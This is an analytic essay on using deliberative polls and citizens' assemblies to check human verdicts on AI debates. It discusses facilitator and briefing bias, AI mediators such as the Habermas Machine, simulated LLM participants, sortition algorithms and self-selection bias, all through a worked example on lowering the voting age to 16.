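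*Beyond Polarization* also used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from a third event, which had 617 participants from American colleges and universities. The more support speakers expressed for a proposal, the further their group moved towards it. Opinion rose about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10 in groups whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive than in groups whose statements averaged neutral. Participants who had said nothing about the proposal also moved, though less. These shifts could reflect persuasion or silent members conforming to the rest of their group.

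Support had a detectably greater effect in groups where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but not in groups where they raised more new points. If polarization comes from the pool of arguments, and people respond to arguments they haven't heard before, new points should have the most influence. The result is at most weak evidence against that explanation, because the estimate for novelty is imprecise and a language model may have misjudged what was new to the listeners.

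### Polls or assemblies as the standard

A deliberative poll is better than a citizens' assembly for checking individual verdicts on AI debates, because poll participants don't have to agree on a joint text. Assembly members who have spent several weekends negotiating one have good reasons to move their positions closer together that are unrelated to what each would endorse on their own.

If a researcher has to use an assembly, she can privately survey its members after they have heard the evidence but before they start drafting. A second private survey at the end would show how much their opinions shifted during the negotiations. Either way, she should avoid recruiting only from one party or one like-minded town. An AI debate at least supplies an advocate for each side, so a quick verdict could be better informed about the opposing arguments than one reached after a weekend of discussion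 among people who already agree.

She should also calculate P for the people who only read the debate. A judge reading alone has no group to please, but Sunstein notes that hearing both sides can make people more confident in what they already thought. If the judges who leaned towards 16 and those who leaned towards 18 both move further in the direction they leaned, the debate has polarized them without any discussion. An average over all the judges could hide this, so she should report the two sets separately.

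## The influence of facilitators, briefing materials and AI mediators

Even if a researcher avoids like-minded groups and pressure to agree, the answer can still depend on who ran the event. Organisers decide what participants discuss, what they read and which experts they question, and a facilitator decides who speaks next. Many of these choices affect every group in the same way, so a researcher couldn't detect their influence by comparing groups.

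### Where organisers can move the result

| Decision | How it could tilt a deliberation on the voting age | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | "Extending the vote" suggests fairness, while "lowering the age limit" suggests immaturity | Give random halves of the participants different wordings and compare their answers |
| Choosing the options | Two ways of lowering the age compete with each other for support | Ask everyone to rank all the options, and let participants add one |
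| Writing the briefing | The booklet describes a country where young people voted in large numbers and omits one where they didn't | Have people from both sides approve the text |
| Picking experts | Most of the panel already campaigns for votes at 16 | Let each side nominate its own experts |
| Allotting speaking time | Two talkative members fill most of the session | Let everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice |
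| Summarising | The summary leaves out an objection that worried three members | Let members correct the summary, or do without one |
| Drafting recommendations | Whoever writes the first draft decides what the others argue about | Start from rival drafts, and survey members privately |

The choice of which options to offer participants can change the apparent winner even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 45% of participants want to keep the voting age at 18, 30% want to lower it to 16 for all elections, and 25% want to lower it to 16 for local elections only. If each person picks one option, keeping the age at 18 comes first, although 55% want to lower it for at least some elections.

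Organisers usually guard against a slanted briefing by having people on opposing sides check it, as they did for America in One Room. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberative poll on Tanzania's newly discovered natural gas, for which the organisers made a half-hour video. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties helped with the script and approved it. A committee like this can catch a slant that one side notices, but not an assumption that all its members share.

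People who only watched the video learned a little about the gas (their test scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations), but their policy views did not detectably change. Those who also spent two days in Dar es Salaam, questioning experts and talking in small groups, moved by nearly 0.3 standard deviations towards exporting the gas and by about as much against handing out the revenue in cash. The organisers designed the video to be balanced, so this result doesn't rule out that a slanted briefing could move opinion.

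The choice of experts may have mattered more. Participants turned against cash payments, which brought them closer to the views of Tanzania's policy elite, whom Sandefur and colleagues had surveyed separately. This may have happened because the arguments against cash were better, or because the experts mostly shared the elite's opinion. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to different expert panels.

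### Moderators who take a side

A facilitator's influence is easier to test because each group can have a different facilitator. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports an experiment run in autumn 2007 with 107 students on a politics course at Yale University. The students knew they were choosing their coursework and exams by majority vote, but not that they were in an experiment.

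The researchers divided the students at random into 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. The groups discussed the written work for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. In some discussions the moderator read three neutral statements. In others the moderator read three statements supporting one of the options, and nodded or shook their head as students spoke.

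With neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for three short papers and 17% for a short paper and a longer one. Support for three short papers was 14 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for them, and support for the option with a longer paper was 20.5 points higher when the moderator argued for that. On the exam, 94% of students with neutral moderators wanted a midterm and a final, so moderators who argued for that option could add at most six points. Support for it fell by about 20 points when the moderator argued for a single final exam.

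A 20-point shift would reduce support for a voting age of 16 from 58% to 38%. The moderators also had very little freedom, and some told the researchers they felt paralysed by the script. But each biased script combined an endorsement with an argument, so some students may have changed their minds because the argument was good. Undergraduates may also defer to a graduate student more than other adults defer to a stranger.

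The estimates are probably less precise than reported. Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 votes as independent because they had formed the groups at random. But group members influence one another once they start talking, so the design effect applies.

Fair speaking rules can affect the result as well. Spada and Vreeland had some groups limit each turn to a minute and let everyone speak before anyone spoke again. This rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points in the first discussion, whatever the moderator said, but had no significant effect in the second. The rule may have protected a minority that would otherwise have kept quiet, but an organiser who adopts it can still change the result.

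### Moderators who keep their views to themselves

Moderators in deliberative polls are told not to express opinions, so the Yale experiment mainly shows what could happen if they did. Evidence from more ordinary facilitators is mixed. The most worrying result comes from *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006), which studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers assigned civil society leaders and public officials to groups at random. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between these leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and the answers tended to match the leaders' preferences.

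Humphreys and colleagues recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups could have influenced the leaders rather than the reverse. The researchers thought this unlikely, since the leaders would have had to be both very persuasive and very easily persuaded. Still, it would have been better to survey the leaders before the meetings.

Sandefur and colleagues looked for the same effect in Tanzania and found none. They randomly assigned 370 participants to 25 groups and reshuffled the groups halfway through. Participants' opinions did not move towards their facilitator's initial views. The facilitators also did not tend to describe their group's opinion as closer to their own than it was.

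The difference may be due to the safeguards in Tanzania, where facilitators were told to stay mostly passive, groups did not vote or seek consensus, and participants answered privately by phone some weeks later. But with only 25 groups at a time, a modest facilitator effect would have been hard to detect. Spada and Vreeland also cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues that found no robust difference in policy opinions between groups with active and passive moderators, none of whom gave their views. Actively running a discussion seems much less risky than arguing for an answer.

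### Automated moderators

An automated moderator can run a discussion about the voting age without taking a position on it. Stanford researchers built an automated moderator because they hoped to hold very large numbers of discussions at once, and training thousands of human moderators would be too hard, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting video platform, which queues speakers, nudges participants and keeps the group to its agenda. Participants also help with the moderation.

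*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a Finnish experiment that compared automated with human moderation. The researchers recruited 671 people for a deliberative poll on drug policy and fuel prices, and assigned them by lottery to face-to-face groups with a human moderator, online groups with a human moderator, or online groups with automated moderation. Each group had about ten people, and everyone received the same briefing and could question experts. Opinions changed in the same direction under all three arrangements, and the size of the change differed only slightly.

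This result is encouraging for a researcher who needs many groups, although a study with about 22 groups in each arm could not rule out a small difference. The study also varied only how the discussion was run. If the briefing was slanted, all three arrangements would have passed on the slant, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

### AI that adds arguments or looks for agreement

Newer systems take part in the discussion itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a chatbot that follows a conversation and introduces arguments nobody has made. In two randomised experiments, the chatbot significantly widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI system. This could help a group whose members all lean the same way. But a group discussing the voting age could always hear another argument, and the bot's output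 determines which ones are treated as missing.

Other systems look for agreement. *Beyond Moderation* tests "Dynamic Deliberation", in which an AI system drafts consensus statements and participants vote on them between rounds of discussion. A draft such as "most of us think sixteen-year-olds are mature enough" could influence the next round even if the group later rejects it.

*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of AI facilitator in a small Dutch experiment. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed offshore wind power and compulsory energy improvements to homes. Each group had one 15-minute session with each type of facilitator, which spoke every three minutes. The "supportive" facilitator summarised the discussion and suggested common ground. The "deliberative" one presented a character whose views were missing from the discussion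 and argued from that point of view. The researchers based these characters on a national climate consultation with over 12,000 participants.

Two of the four groups with the supportive facilitator moved further in the direction they already leaned, while most groups with the deliberative facilitator became more moderate. Participants also rated the deliberative facilitator higher for balancing the arguments (5.17 vs. 3.98) and for making it easier to disagree with the group (4.50 vs. 3.86).

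The results fit the idea that groups polarize because they hear lopsided arguments, but there are far too few results to settle it. Xia and colleagues call them descriptive and did not test whether the difference in polarization could be due to chance. No group met without an AI facilitator, so the supportive facilitator may have made two groups more extreme or may just have failed to stop them from becoming so. A group whose views become more moderate has also not necessarily reached better ones.

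### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes the group's position itself. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2024, after experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure with examples, including whether to lower the voting age to 16.

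1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32.
3. Another model predicts from each member's paragraph how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
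6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. Members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Of the system's parts, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The researchers then repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample, and again found that groups' opinions moved in the same direction on certain topics.

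The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, but its revised statements gave minorities more than their share. That may be a good way to find wording that everyone can accept, but it could make the statements misleading as a record of opinion. For example, a group that favours a voting age of 16 by four to one might end up with a statement that sounds evenly divided.

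In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that high ratings don't show that people reasoned their way to common ground. The machine might only have produced wording that nobody minded. Members were less divided afterwards, which suggests that some changed their minds but doesn't show why. They also exchanged views through the machine instead of talking to one another.

The Habermas Machine is a doubtful reference standard for AI debate because a full round on one question takes about 15 minutes, hardly longer than reading a debate, and because both systems reward text that people approve of. It might be more useful within a longer deliberation, if researchers compare debate verdicts with members' private answers rather than with the machine's statement.

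### When the same models argue, brief and summarise

If organisers use AI to save time, the deliberation may be less independent of the debate it is supposed to check. Suppose a company's model argues both sides of a debate on the voting age, drafts the briefing for a weekend deliberation, and summarises what each group said. If the model produces many good arguments about young people paying tax but only weak ones about maturity, the case for 18 will be weak in both the debate and the briefing. The debate's judges and the deliberation's participants may then both favour 16 because of the same weakness, and their agreement would make the debate look more accurate than it was.

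Using another company's model for the briefing may not help much, since Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes. Human participants offer some protection against these shared mistakes. For example, a teacher in the group may raise a point about sixteen-year-olds that was missing from every model's output, although the AI summary might then leave it out.

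A researcher could measure the problem by having two companies' models and a human team each write a briefing, then randomly assigning the briefings to groups. Each model would also produce debates. If verdicts match the deliberated views more often when the same model wrote both the debate and the briefing, that model's slant probably explains part of the match. If verdicts match equally well with either model's briefing but less well with the human team's, the models may share a slant. The human team would have to work without AI, and independent readers should check that its briefing is as clear and complete as the others.

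### Replacing the participants with AI

A researcher might also replace the participants with language models, since simulating citizens costs far less than hosting 500 people for a weekend. Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index to test whether groups of language models deliberate as people do. The index measures whether people who share reasons also share policy preferences, so a group can score well without agreeing.

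Before and after deliberating, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as "most sixteen-year-olds are mature enough to vote", and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their policy rankings correlate. If two women see the considerations alike but rank the policies in opposite orders, the two correlations are far apart. With C for a person's ratings, P for her policy ranking and ρ for the correlation between two people's answers:

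index = 1 − 2 × the average, over all pairs, of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|

Suppose the two correlations differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for the three pairs of people in a group. The average difference is 0.3, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A group scores 1 if the two correlations are equal for every pair, even if its members disagree about everything. A question about the voting age would need at least three options, one of which might be votes at 16 in local elections only, because two people's rankings of two options can only be identical or opposite.

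A high score doesn't show that a group's reasons are sound. Five identical people would score 1 without any discussion, so Flechtner also measured how far apart members' answers were. A briefing that taught everyone the same false link between a reason and a policy might also raise the score, although Flechtner cites research on 19 deliberations in which the index was robust to expert framing.

Flechtner reports 1,980 simulated runs in which five AI agents considered one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the runs the agents deliberated for two rounds, and in the rest they answered the survey twice without deliberating. Some of the deliberating agents received detailed instructions to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature agreement.

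| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Change in the index | +0.029, with detailed instructions | +0.099 |
| Average distance between members' answers at the start | About 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The AI agents were about as respectful and well reasoned as the human speakers, who came from a European deliberative poll. But the agents' gain in the index was less than a third of the human gain, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.004 to 0.076) included zero. The largest gain was on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The score fell on more ethically contested questions, such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

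The agents' opinions also varied only about a third as much as the humans' at the start. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance between opinions to about 9.5, still half the human figure. Agents rarely defended incompatible positions and more often elaborated on a view they already shared. A simulated deliberation would therefore probably miss much of the disagreement that a reference standard needs to record.

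Giving agents different opinions did not solve this. In a pilot with 60 simulated deliberations, Flechtner gave each agent a viewpoint based on real participants' answers. The starting distance rose to 27.7, higher than in human groups, but the index did not improve. People in the human assemblies came to agree more about policies than about considerations, whereas the agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies. Flechtner takes the agents' pattern as a sign that they adjusted their reasons to fit their policies.

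The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because two rounds among five agents is much less deliberation than a citizens' assembly gets. The main experiment used models from 2025, and newer or specially trained ones might do better. But Flechtner also cites an earlier comparison of 54 language models with 526 people, in which the newest reasoning models did not systematically outperform the others. Simulated participants could still be useful for testing a briefing before an event, but they shouldn't be the standard for checking human verdicts, particularly if similar models also argued the debates.

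### Measuring the organisers' influence

A researcher can estimate how much facilitators and briefings affect a deliberation, such as one on the voting age, by assigning both at random.

1. Two teams write separate briefing packs without seeing each other's drafts, and a committee with members from both sides approves both.
2. The researcher recruits 20 facilitators and privately records their own views on the voting age before they meet anyone.
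3. She assigns 480 people at random to 40 groups of 12. Each facilitator leads two groups on separate weekends, one with each pack, and a lottery decides which pack comes first.
4. All participants answer privately before and after deliberating, and every group questions the same experts.

The obvious measure of facilitators' influence is the share of the variation between groups that is associated with their facilitators, but this share can be large by chance. With 20 facilitators and 40 groups, the expected share is (20 − 1) / (40 − 1), about 49%, even if facilitators have no effect. Researchers would need to subtract this chance share before concluding that facilitators mattered. The same caution applies to the São Tomé figure of over a third.

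She can instead subtract each pack's average from its groups' results, then correlate the results of each facilitator's two groups. If facilitators have no influence, the correlation should be about zero. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that facilitators explain roughly 20% of the remaining variation. With only 20 facilitators, though, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. With 100, the range would narrow to about 0 to 0.4. Automated moderation would remove differences between facilitators, but one automated moderator could still push every group in the same direction.

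The researcher can use facilitators' recorded views for a more specific test. If groups whose facilitators favour 16 move further towards 16 than other groups, the facilitators are probably passing on their opinions. The researcher could then replace the facilitators, give them a script or use a speaking queue, and repeat the test.

The effect of the packs is the difference between the average result of the 20 groups that used one pack and the average result of the 20 that used the other. If group averages have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference smaller than about 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. Two packs can't show how much a third might have changed the result, so using several teams would be better if the budget allows. If the two packs lead to clearly different levels of support for 16, the researcher should report both results and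 shouldn't mark a set of debate verdicts as wrong for matching only one of them.

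## Who takes part and whom they represent

Most people invited to spend a weekend deliberating don't agree to do it. Even if every facilitator and briefing pack led to the same answer, that answer would come only from the people who agreed. A researcher who wants to know what the public would think of a voting age of 16 after deliberating therefore has to ask who is missing and how differently they might have answered.

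### From invitation to first session

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw the final panel from those who volunteer. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes this process for Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly with 110 members. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits such panels, wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, which contained about 60,000 eligible people. Of these, 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered, which is within the typical range of 2% to 5%.

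Some people are left out before they can accept or refuse an invitation. Someone with no fixed address, for example, may never receive a letter. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, count biased population lists among the main threats to representativeness, along with low acceptance rates and small samples.

Organisers learn nothing about the people who don't reply, so Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with respondents to a general population survey. They estimated that education had the strongest effect, with highly educated people the most likely to volunteer. Older people, city dwellers, men and non-white people also volunteered at higher rates. The pattern for men may not hold elsewhere, because Luskin and colleagues list men among the groups that tend to be missing from deliberative events, even when organisers sample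 at random. The pattern for education is more consistent. Luskin and colleagues also report it, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no quotas, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education.

Interest in the subject may matter more than any of these. Luskin and colleagues say that the people least interested in a topic and those who know least about it are also under-represented. In the British climate pool, only four volunteers said they were "not at all concerned" about climate change. A proportional share of the 110 seats would have been 6.5, which implies that about 3,500 of the people invited felt this way. By that estimate, roughly one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited. The four may also be unusual among unconcerned people, since they were willing to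 spend several weekends discussing the climate.

Assemblies lose more people after selection. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Months often pass between selection and the first session, and some members withdraw or don't turn up. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Assos and colleagues suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

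Dropout can be small when an event is short and organisers pay for travel. All but three of the 526 people in America in One Room stayed to the end. "Shaping Our Future", an online deliberative poll of young Americans in May 2021, had 590 participants on its first day and 544 on its second. Attendance fell by 12% among participants who were not yet studying for a bachelor's degree and by 6.5% among the rest.

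Organisers often keep alternates ready to replace missing members. Assos and colleagues designed a method for choosing them. It uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the panel's balance on average. When they tested it on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, its predictions were accurate for only one. Better records would probably help, but alternates also come from the volunteers, so they can't stand in for people who never volunteered.

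### Drawing a panel by lottery

A simple lottery among volunteers would produce a panel with too many graduates. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as requiring 30 to 36 of 100 members to have a degree, and draw a random panel that meets them all.

Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten on the voting age, and the quotas call for four graduates and six non-graduates. Each graduate has a 5% chance and each non-graduate a 30% chance. When quotas cover age, sex, region and education at once, many different lotteries can satisfy them, and some give volunteers much less equal chances than others.

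Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021) that a widely used older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. It added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later, without controlling each volunteer's overall chance of selection. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, calculates the probabilities for the lottery before drawing anyone.

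1. It finds a few complete panels that meet every quota.
2. It calculates how likely each panel should be so that the volunteer with the lowest chance does as well as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, adds it, and recalculates.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random using the calculated probabilities.

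For one assembly, 321 people volunteered for 30 places, so an equal chance for each would have been 9.3%. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7%. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance LEXIMIN gave any volunteer was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. Organisers in Michigan ran the final draw in public. They numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits to choose one. Each volunteer could check how many of the panels she was on.

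This is a clear improvement for the volunteers, and it also helps researchers, because a method that almost never picks certain kinds of people may exclude their views. But LEXIMIN equalizes chances only among people who have already volunteered. In their 2020 paper, Flanigan and colleagues tried to give everyone in the general population an equal chance of reaching the panel. If a woman had a 1% chance of volunteering and her neighbour had a 5% chance, their method would make her five times as likely as her neighbour to be chosen from the pool. In simulations based on the climate assembly, this gave people nearly equal chances overall.

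### What quotas can't correct

The 2020 method assumes that a person's chance of volunteering depends only on traits the organisers have recorded. Trust in government is a plausible exception, because someone who expects officials to ignore the result has little reason to take part.

Suppose half the public trusts the government, and 6% of those people volunteer, compared with 2% of the distrustful half. Three-quarters of the volunteers will then be trusting. If 70% of trusting people and 40% of distrustful people would favour a voting age of 16 after deliberating, support would be 55% among the whole public but 62.5% among volunteers. If trust is unrelated to age, sex and education, quotas on all three would not reduce this error.

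The obvious remedy is a quota for trust, or for opinions on the voting age, but this works only if enough distrustful people volunteer and if they resemble the distrustful people who don't. Volunteers may also misreport their traits to improve their chances of selection, and they can lie more easily about an opinion than about an age. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) tries to limit this problem. Quotas on single traits also don't protect combinations of them, so a panel could have the right number of women and of young people but very few young women. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) considers, among other questions, how many seats such unprotected groups should get. Its answer is to make the choice of panel as random as the quotas permit, which leaves organisers no discretion over anything the quotas don't fix.

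A large majority doesn't solve the problem either. In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange with Spada and Peixoto, a practitioner says that his assemblies require at least 80% support for a proposal, and that this threshold and stratified selection reduce the worry about small samples. The threshold does help with chance. If a random panel of 100 gives a proposal 80% support, it is very unlikely that most of the public would have opposed it under the same conditions. But if the people who declined to take part would have thought differently, a high level of support among those who accepted doesn't show that.

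### How much the missing people could matter

The possible effect of the people who declined is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of invited people who accept, s the support among them after deliberation, and u the support there would have been among the others if they had deliberated too:

support in the whole population = p × s + (1 − p) × u

Suppose 5% of the people invited accept, and 62% of them end up favouring a voting age of 16. Suppose also that there is no chance error and that the panel is representative of everyone who accepted. Support in the population would be 3.1% (0.05 × 0.62) if nobody who declined would have favoured 16, and 98.1% (3.1% + 95%) if all of them would have. The result is therefore compatible with almost any level of public support. The range is as wide as the share of people who declined, so inviting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it if 95% still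 declined. Even with 80% support among those who accepted, the range would run from 4% to 99%.

Nobody believes the extremes, but ruling them out takes assumptions, and a researcher should state which ones she is making.

| Assumption about the people who declined | Support if everyone had deliberated |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% to 98.1% |
| Half favour 16 now, and deliberation would change that share by at most 20 points | 31.6% to 69.6% |
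| Their support after deliberation would be within 10 points of the participants' | 52.5% to 71.5% |
| They would have answered just as the participants did | 62% |

The 62% majority for 16 is less secure than it looks. It would disappear if support among the people who declined were below 49.4%, only about 13 points lower than among participants.

The second assumption is partly testable. Many people who won't give up a weekend will answer a two-minute questionnaire, which would show how many of them favour 16 now. The researcher can't observe how much deliberation would have changed their opinions, but she can measure the change among participants who started with similar opinions and allow for a larger one.

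For the third, she could vary how hard she tries to recruit people. Suppose she offers a random half of those invited a much larger payment, plus childcare, and 15% of them accept instead of 5%. If 56% of this larger group finish in favour of 16, and everyone who would have come for the smaller payment also came for the larger one, then support among the extra recruits was 53%. This would mean that people who are harder to recruit are less keen on 16, and those who still refused might be less keen again. If support stayed at 62%, it would be more believable that participants resemble everyone else, though 85% of those invited would still be missing. Deliberative polls already pay participants, partly to attract people who wouldn't come for the topic alone.

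### Influence inside the room

People who attend may still have unequal influence. If graduates do most of the talking and others defer to them, a panel with the right number of non-graduates could end up with graduates' opinions.

In their analysis of 21 deliberative polls, Luskin and colleagues call movement towards the advantaged members' initial views "domination". For each group and issue they calculate:

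D = (average after − average before) × R

R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. Suppose a group's average support for a voting age of 16 starts at 0.60 and its graduates start at 0.70. If the group ends at 0.63, D is 0.03. If it ends at 0.57, D is −0.03, because the group has moved away from the graduates' initial position.

Groups moved towards the advantaged members' views in only 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on whether advantage meant being male, better educated, richer or all three. The average D stayed within 0.015 of zero. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on each of the three single measures.

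This is good evidence against routine deference, but it doesn't show that everyone had an equal say. Graduates could keep an issue off the agenda without moving anyone's answer towards theirs. If a group moves towards its graduates, the graduates may have had better arguments, so a positive D wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong.

"Shaping Our Future" recorded participants' views and how long they spoke in online groups of about ten with an automated moderator. They spoke for an average of three and a half minutes on the first day. Men spoke for 34% longer than women and other participants on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke for 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. People with a bachelor's degree or more also spoke longer than those still studying for one. Sixty-one of 589 participants never spoke on the first day,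 and people with less education were more likely to be silent. But on the second day, participants with less education spoke for 26% longer than the bachelor's students, perhaps because they felt they had more to say about that day's topics, a climate jobs programme and economic inequality.

Opinions didn't follow speaking time closely. Groups moved towards the advantaged members' initial views in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on the definition of advantage. For men the figure was 55% of 448 cases, a little more than chance alone would usually produce. But the analysis covered 11 definitions, and several cases came from the same group, so this is weak evidence of male influence. A participant's distance from the most expressive quarter of the group helped to predict their final opinion on only two of eight proposals, and the two effects ran in opposite directions. Most participants came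 from 35 colleges and universities, so the results may not apply to groups with a wider mix of ages and education.

For a deliberation on the voting age, the researcher should record speaking time and calculate D for education, sex and age. She should also ask participants privately whether they held anything back.

### When voters disagree with an assembly

Ireland has held several referendums after citizens' assemblies, and these seem to test whether assemblies speak for the public. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the removal of the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, each after an assembly had recommended change. Flanigan and colleagues (2021) credit the assemblies with leading to both reforms.

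In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed a citizens' assembly on gender equality. One would have extended the constitution's idea of the family beyond marriage. The other would have replaced a passage about women's life in the home with one about care within families.

The assembly's agreement with the vote is weaker evidence for assemblies than it looks. According to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, public opinion on abortion had already shifted before the assembly met, while politicians had avoided the subject. An assembly that only reflected existing opinion would have matched the vote as well as one that improved on it.

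The 2024 defeats don't show that the assembly was wrong, either. Voters and assembly members answered different questions. The assembly wanted the state to have a duty to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's text committed the state only to "strive" to support it. Someone who agreed with the assembly could reasonably have voted no. Voters also had a campaign instead of months of briefings, and they too were self-selected, since many people didn't vote.

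Even if the wording had been identical, the gap could have had two causes. Suppose 62% of an assembly ends up favouring a voting age of 16, but only 40% of the public does. If 50% of members favoured it when they arrived, 10 points of the 22-point gap come from who took part and 12 from what happened during the assembly. If 60% favoured it when they arrived, 20 of the 22 points come from who took part. Organisers can separate the two causes by asking members exactly the question the public was asked, before the first session. But even if members start with the same opinions as the public, we can't be sure that other people would have changed their minds in the same way.

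Deliberation is supposed to change people's views. A referendum can therefore show whether voters accept an assembly's proposal, but it can't be used to check whether the assembly reached the right answer.

### Matching judges to deliberators

In any comparison between AI debate and deliberation, the two groups' answers may differ simply because different people take part. People who judge debates online for a small payment are a different population from people who give up weekends for an assembly. *DeliberationBench*, for example, compared online recruits with participants in earlier polls.

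The researcher can correct for recorded differences by weighting. Suppose 70% of the judges and 35% of the deliberators have degrees. After reading a debate on the voting age, 70% of the graduate judges and 45% of the other judges favour setting it at 16.

- Unweighted, 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 45% = 62.5% of judges favour 16.
- With the deliberators' mix of education, 0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 45% = 53.75% do.

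If 54% of the deliberators favour 16, the correction almost closes a gap of more than eight points. It also loses some precision, because each non-graduate's answer now counts more than four times as much as each graduate's. A sample of 1,000 judges weighted this way is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 630.

Matching on education alone won't be enough. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes pools of volunteers as heavily self-selected on ideology as well as demographics. The researcher should therefore also match judges and deliberators on party, interest in politics and, above all, opinion on the voting age, all measured before they read or discuss anything. If she matched them on knowledge afterwards, she would remove from the comparison part of what the debate or the weekend had taught them.

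Weighting fails when one sample lacks a group altogether. If no deliberator opposed votes at 16 at the start, the judges who did have no counterparts, and the researcher should restrict her comparison to the kinds of people found in both samples. Weighting also can't remove differences in traits that nobody recorded, such as patience or trust.

Assigning people from a single sample to the two processes by lottery avoids both problems, provided that everyone agrees to do either task before learning which one they will get. But both groups will still consist of people willing to give up a weekend, so a close match between verdicts and deliberated views would be evidence about people like them. Extending that finding to everyone else would require the same assumptions as before about those who declined.
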